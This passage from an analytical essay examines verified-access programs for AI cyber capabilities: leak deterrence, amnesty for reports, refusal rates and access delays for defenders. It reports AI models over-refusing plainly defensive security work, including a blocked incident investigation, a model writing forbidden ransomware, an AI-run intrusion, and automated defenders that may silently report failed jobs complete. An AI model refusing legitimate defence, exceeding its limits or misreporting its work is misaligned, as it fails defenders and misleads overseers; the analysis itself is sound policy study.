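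Unpredictable shutdowns also weaken revocation as a deterrent, because a bank that expects to lose the model even if it follows the rules has less reason to follow them. Konrad Rieck, a researcher at TU Berlin, warned in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that US models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons".

### The expected cost of leaking

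A person who considers leaking can compare what she would gain with what she expects to lose:

expected cost = chance that someone notices the leak × chance of attribution × chance of a sanction × size of the sanction

Suppose someone notices half of all leaks, investigators trace 30% of the leaks noticed to the right person, and half of the people they identify face a sanction. The chance that a leak leads to a sanction is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If losing access and the work that depends on it would cost an analyst $100,000, her expected cost is $7,500, so a buyer's offer of $10,000 would more than cover it.

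To outweigh that offer, the developer could raise the sanction above $133,000. Alternatively, it could double the chance of attribution to 60%, which would raise the expected cost to $15,000. Attribution has the most room to improve in this example because it could rise more than threefold, while the other two chances could only double.

Different safeguards raise different factors:

- Decoys and usage monitoring make it more likely that someone notices a leak, and so do colleagues who report what they see.
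- Logs, individual logins, per-customer watermarks and canary traps help with attribution. Zero data retention lowers the chance of attribution if nobody else keeps the text.
- Clear terms make a sanction more likely once the developer knows who leaked.
- Identity checks increase the size of the sanction, because a banned user can't simply return under another name. Contractual damages and criminal charges can increase it further.

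Repeated leaking is easier to deter than a single leak. At a 7.5% risk of sanction per leak, someone who leaks ten times has about a 54% chance of being sanctioned at least once, if the risks are independent. Catching her once would often be enough to end the series. But if the first leak earns her enough, she may never leak again.

The formula assumes that a potential leaker knows the odds of being caught, but she can only guess them. A developer that catches most leakers but never says so may deter fewer people than one that catches some and announces it. Developers can publish how many users they removed and why without explaining how they found them.

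### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size, but real offenders don't seem to treat the two as equal. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. In a 2017 review, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found much stronger evidence that crime responds to policing than that it responds to harsher sentences.

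Studies of employees who break security rules are less consistent. John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies and found that the perceived severity of sanctions discouraged misuse more than their certainty did. Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance (2010) found that employees' excuses, such as the belief that nobody would be harmed, predicted their intention to break the rules better than fear of sanctions did. A 2019 meta-analysis by Simon Trang and Benjamin Brendel found that deterrence theory explains malicious violations better than other kinds.

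Much of this research relies on what people say they would do in an imagined situation. Someone who says a harsh penalty would stop her may act differently when a friend asks for a favor. The penalties compared also differ from those in research on crime. Extending a ten-year prison sentence may change few people's minds, but the difference between a reprimand and losing a job could matter a great deal. The employee studies are therefore a weak reason to doubt Nagin's conclusion, but a fair reason to think penalties must be large enough to take seriously.

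### Professionals, spies and careless users

Nagin's conclusion probably applies to vetted professionals, though the strength of the effect may differ. Much street crime is impulsive, while a security tester has time to think before she sells an exploit. She also has a salary and a reputation to lose, so even a modest chance of discovery could deter her. Losing access to one model may not deter her if she can apply to a competitor's program the next day. Developers could share lists of the people they have removed, but a false accusation would then shut an innocent tester out of several programs.

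A professional who feels safe from detection is much harder to deter. Peter Williams had a senior job and a lot to lose, but he could see his employer's logs and ran its leak investigation, so he had reason to think his risk was low. The threat of a longer prison sentence might not have stopped him, but denying him control of the logs would have made it more likely that the leak would be traced to him.

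Spies may care little about losing access. A government can pay an agent more than her career is worth, or threaten her family. If she lives abroad, it can also protect her from arrest. Revoking her access still prevents her from making more requests, even if the threat of losing it did not deter her.

People who leak for a cause may accept punishment to inform the public, or even welcome the attention. A trusted way to report wrongdoing could work better on some of them than a threat, because it would give them another way to act on their concern.

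A careless user, such as an analyst who pastes an exploit into the wrong chat, hasn't weighed a benefit against a 7.5% risk. Sanctions can make her more careful in general, but a warning before she sends a file outside the company would address the mistake more directly.

### Punishing the whole company

A developer that traces a leak to a bank but not to a person can still cut off the whole bank. This punishes up to 74 innocent testers for one colleague's leak, but it gives the bank a strong reason to supervise its staff. The bank can monitor its network, question employees and discipline them, none of which the developer can do.

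However, the same threat can make the bank hide a leak. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made this argument about corporate crime in 1994. A company that monitors its employees may prevent some crimes, but it also produces evidence that the authorities can use against it. If the authorities punish the company just as severely for crimes it uncovers itself, it may monitor less.

Suppose access is worth $1 million a year to the bank, and the penalty for a leak is a year without it. The bank discovers a leak that the developer doesn't know about. If it reports the leak, it loses $1 million for certain. If it stays silent and faces the same 7.5% risk of a sanction, it expects to lose $75,000. The bank would be better off financially reporting the leak only if it would lose less than 27 days of access by doing so.

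The developer can make reporting more attractive by punishing concealment consistently. If it removed every company it caught hiding a leak, the risk in this example would double to 15%, and the bank would gain by reporting even if it lost up to about 54 days. The developer would need evidence that the bank knew about the leak, since a company can't report one it never discovered.

### Amnesty for prompt reports

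A developer could go further and promise that a company keeps its access if it reports a leak promptly, hands over the leaked file and fixes the cause. Anthropic's page on CVP includes no such promise. The developer would give up a sanction it would seldom have imposed anyway, and in return would learn of leaks early enough for the software's makers to patch the flaws.

Aviation has used a similar arrangement since the 1970s. American pilots can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a program run by NASA. If a pilot files a report within ten days of accidentally breaking a rule, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't use it.

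Those limits address the objection that people would leak on purpose and then confess. An AI developer could likewise protect a bank that reports an employee's leak without protecting an employee who sold an exploit. It could also refuse amnesty if managers took part, or if the bank reported the leak only after learning of an investigation. A bank that reported the same kind of accident every month would have to show that it had fixed the cause before receiving amnesty again.

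The protection also has to cover the people who notice leaks. Members of Jack Teixeira's unit withheld what they knew partly because they feared security officials would overreact. An analyst who sends a file to the wrong person will probably keep quiet if she expects to lose her job for admitting it, even if the developer has promised not to punish her employer. The developer could therefore grant the company amnesty only if it doesn't punish employees who promptly report their own honest mistakes.

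## What the safeguards cost legitimate defenders

Friction is the time, money, capability and privacy that safeguards take from defenders who do nothing wrong. A bank's red team faces it once when it applies for access and hands over documents, and again each time the model refuses a legitimate request. Friction also includes the work that testers never attempt because they expect a refusal or because their bank never applied for access.

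### The wait for access

Anthropic gave these review times for CVP in late 2026:

| Approval | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but running late because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | No target, but longer than Red Team Access |
| Each service or product for clients | About one week |
| Mythos through a cloud provider | About five business days after CVP approval |

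Anthropic doesn't publish how long reviews take. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by a technology services company, mentions applicants who reported approval within a business day. These reports are weak evidence about Red Team Access, for which Anthropic checks much more. In August, OpenAI gave no target time for Daybreak and warned that applicants who pass the identity check quickly may still wait for access.

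A firm that tests other companies' systems needs two weeks of review for Red Team Access and another week for its client service. If the reviews run one after the other, the firm would miss a two-week job that started on the day it applied. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

Companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock may not be able to join CVP. The program normally requires that people can review automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. Anthropic therefore accepts Bedrock customers only if they are exempt from its data retention rule, though it plans to also admit those that store the monitoring data themselves. Other Bedrock customers can use Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud, but their security staff may have to approve it first.

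### What OpenAI's refusal test measures

In OpenAI's internal test of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests without Daybreak Blue and only 2.0% with it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model, completed 57.3%, so until August 2026 even researchers OpenAI had vetted to use it were refused on over 40% of such requests.

The test counts how often a model answers, not whether the answers work. OpenAI published one sample request, for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the program. A red team might need it, but so might a thief trying to take over people's accounts. Refusing such a request from an unknown user is not clearly a mistake, so the 98.5% of requests that GPT-5.6 Sol did not fulfill is not a rate of wrongful refusals.

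A team with only Blue access also loses less capability than the gap between 2% and 95% suggests. On a hard exploit-writing benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. It also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, because the specialized model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

### An independent test of defensive requests

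*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, tested three models on 2,390 plainly defensive prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

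The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing the weak points an attacker could use), 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, and none of those about reading logs.

Telling the models that the work was authorized seemed to make refusals more likely. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned permission more often when they asked for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues also rephrased refused prompts to leave it out. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models don't always give the same answer, so resending the refused prompts unchanged might also have lowered the rate.

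Such claims are unreliable because attackers also say they have permission. Verified access lets the developer check the claim once, outside the conversation. The finding therefore supports programs like CVP, at least for defenders who can get into them.

The percentages are a poor guide to refusals today. All three models date from 2024, and the software counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. The test did not cover approved CVP or Daybreak accounts, and no independent test appears to cover them.

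### Reports from blocked and approved researchers

In June 2026, security researcher Matt Suiche complained that Anthropic's public Fable model treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes him as saying the safeguard "seems to be keyword based". But in the older models that Campbell and colleagues tested, a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.827, where 0.5 is chance, while attack-related words and claims of permission scored only 0.572. Fable's safeguards may work differently, but if they also respond to meaning, avoiding certain words won't help an honest programmer much.

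Approval doesn't always make the safeguards more accurate. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about new settings in the version-control program Git. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question as a violation of its usage policy. Helton applied to CVP and got access a few days later, with a warning that ransomware was still forbidden. The model then wrote ransomware for him anyway. This is one person's experience with the older, single-level program, but it shows that the same safeguards can block harmless work and miss plainly harmful requests.

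The most serious public case of safeguards hindering defenders followed an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI system had carried out the attack, and investigators wanted to use other models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours work that it said would usually take days.

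Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, wrote that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face did not say by how much. Hugging Face also did not say whether it had applied for CVP or Daybreak, so the case is better evidence about the public models than about the vetted tiers. Few other companies could have switched as easily, because running open models is part of Hugging Face's business.

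Practitioners in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) said that even vetted users could get a full answer one day and a refusal of the same request the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, noted that testers try to exploit a flaw to confirm that it is dangerous, so an unexpected refusal can leave a team unsure whether the flaw needs urgent repair.

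A refusal can also take time to diagnose. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to check the account, project, key, model and saved settings first, because a refusal may come from a wrong setting or a deliberate limit. A person can check these settings or rephrase the request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender may fail silently and report the job complete.

### Work that nobody attempts

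Cisco Talos advises security teams to track their refusal rate, but that rate can fall while the model helps them less. Suppose an analyst sends a model 100 questions about malware in a month, and it refuses 30. The next month she works through the 40 most sensitive questions without the model, sends it the other 60, and gets five refusals. Her refusal rate drops from 30% to 8%, but the model answers 55 of her questions instead of 70.

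Some teams keep their most valuable work off hosted models for privacy. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues search for flaws and write exploits on local systems to keep the material under their control. They use the strongest hosted models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese open models.

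A team can prepare by testing a local model before an emergency, as Hugging Face recommends. Cisco Talos suggests software that automatically sends refused requests to such a model. But the team then has to maintain two systems, and buying the hardware can take months. A small company may decide this costs too much and go without help when the hosted model refuses.

### A two-week wait during an attack

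The harm from a slow approval depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose a company has a ten-person security team and no restricted access. On day 0, a flaw in a common software library becomes public, and the team applies for Red Team Access. Attackers begin to exploit the flaw on day 5, and Anthropic approves the team on day 14. The remaining figures are also assumptions:

- The library runs on 200 of the company's systems.
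- Patching takes a system offline, so the team first checks whether attackers could exploit the flaw there.
- Each check takes four hours by hand or half an hour with the restricted model.
- All ten people work eight hours a day without a day off.

| Access | Checks finished | Hours of work | Systems unchecked on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Access from day 0 | Day 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Defense Access from day 2, if it permits the checks | Day 3 | 240 | 0 |
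| Red Team Access from day 14 | Day 10, by hand | 800 | 100 |

Approval on day 14 comes too late to help with this flaw, because the team has already finished without the model. Compared with having access from the start, the wait adds 700 hours of work and leaves 100 systems unchecked when the attacks begin. The result depends heavily on how much time the model saves. If each check still took three hours with the model, immediate access would leave about 67 systems unchecked on day 5, so the wait would account for only 33 of the 100.

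A large bank with a compliance department could have applied months earlier and had access on day 0. Paperwork also takes a smaller share of its staff's time. A 40-hour application would take half a day's work from the whole ten-person team, but 1% of a day's work from a department of 500. The bank probably has a security certificate or an annual report that Anthropic accepts as evidence. A company with neither may need an outside audit or a paid bug bounty program that has run for a year, so its wait could be much longer than 14 days.

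The 75-user cap on Red Team Access would exclude most of the bank's 500 security staff, but the bank can choose its 75 users before an emergency. Small companies can also apply early, though they have to complete paperwork and give up some privacy for access they may never urgently need.

### Whether attackers can get the same ability elsewhere

Safeguards that slow defenders down are easiest to justify if they keep attackers from getting abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. This justification weakens as open-weight models improve, because anyone can download those models, run them without supervision and remove their safeguards.

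*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates how long the advantage lasts. In the institute's tests, GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

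GLM-5.2's best result was on 70 short tasks, where it matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusted the second comparison less because it had fewer such simulations, and none included active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Price is unlikely to stop many attackers, since a full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

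The estimate does not cover the strongest restricted models. AISI warned that it could not predict how quickly open models would match the large improvements seen that April in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later test suggests that open models had not done so by the end of July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI's joint study with an American government testing center, placed the new Chinese model significantly below the latest leading models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive tasks without objection.

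Restrictions therefore do little to stop attackers from doing work that an open model already does well. They are more useful against advanced exploit writing. Lawfare describes a similar split in an evaluation of the older Kimi 2.5, which was competitive with leading models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Developers could use independent tests like AISI's to decide when to relax a restriction, and could still monitor their hosted models and ban users afterward.

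Even a temporary advantage is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. If attackers get the same ability after four months, a 14-day wait for approval uses up about 12% of the head start. If they get it after seven months, the wait uses up about 7%. A defender who never gets approved loses the whole head start, and excluding that defender doesn't delay attackers any further.

Cisco Talos argues that the friction from safeguards was justified when closed models were far ahead, but that defenders now gain less by accepting it. The argument is strong for malware analysis and other routine defense, but weaker for the most advanced exploit work, where Kimi K3 still trailed by a wide margin.

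### Reducing the cost

Anthropic already lets applicants for Red Team or Specialized Access use a lower tier during the review if they qualify for it. This adds little leak risk, because they could have had the lower tier anyway. Granting Red Team Access before the review is finished would be much riskier. If 20 of 2,000 applicants used forged documents, as in the earlier illustration, and each had access for 14 days, they would have 280 days of use in total. Anthropic could reject them afterwards, but they would keep every exploit they had requested.

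A reusable credential would save defenders time by letting them prove their identity and qualifications once to join several programs, but one mistaken approval could let a forger into all of them. Suppose two developers each catch 90% of forgers, and their mistakes are independent. A forger who applies to both has a 19% chance of getting into at least one program and a 1% chance of getting into both. If both developers relied on one shared check that also catches 90%, the forger would have a 10% chance of getting into both. The developers would also need to tell each other quickly when they withdraw a credential.

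Developers could match the checks more closely to the task. For example, a company that proves it controls a server could get help testing it with fewer checks on its staff. This would work well for software that only the company uses. But if the software is widely used, an exploit tested on the company's server would also work on other people's, so proof of control would do little to limit the harm from a leak.

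A developer could approve companies in advance to switch on a higher tier for a few days during an attack. The ten-person team would then have had help on day 0 without holding Red Team Access all year. An insider could declare a false emergency to get exploits, so the developer could require two people at the company to request the switch, and could review afterwards what they asked for.
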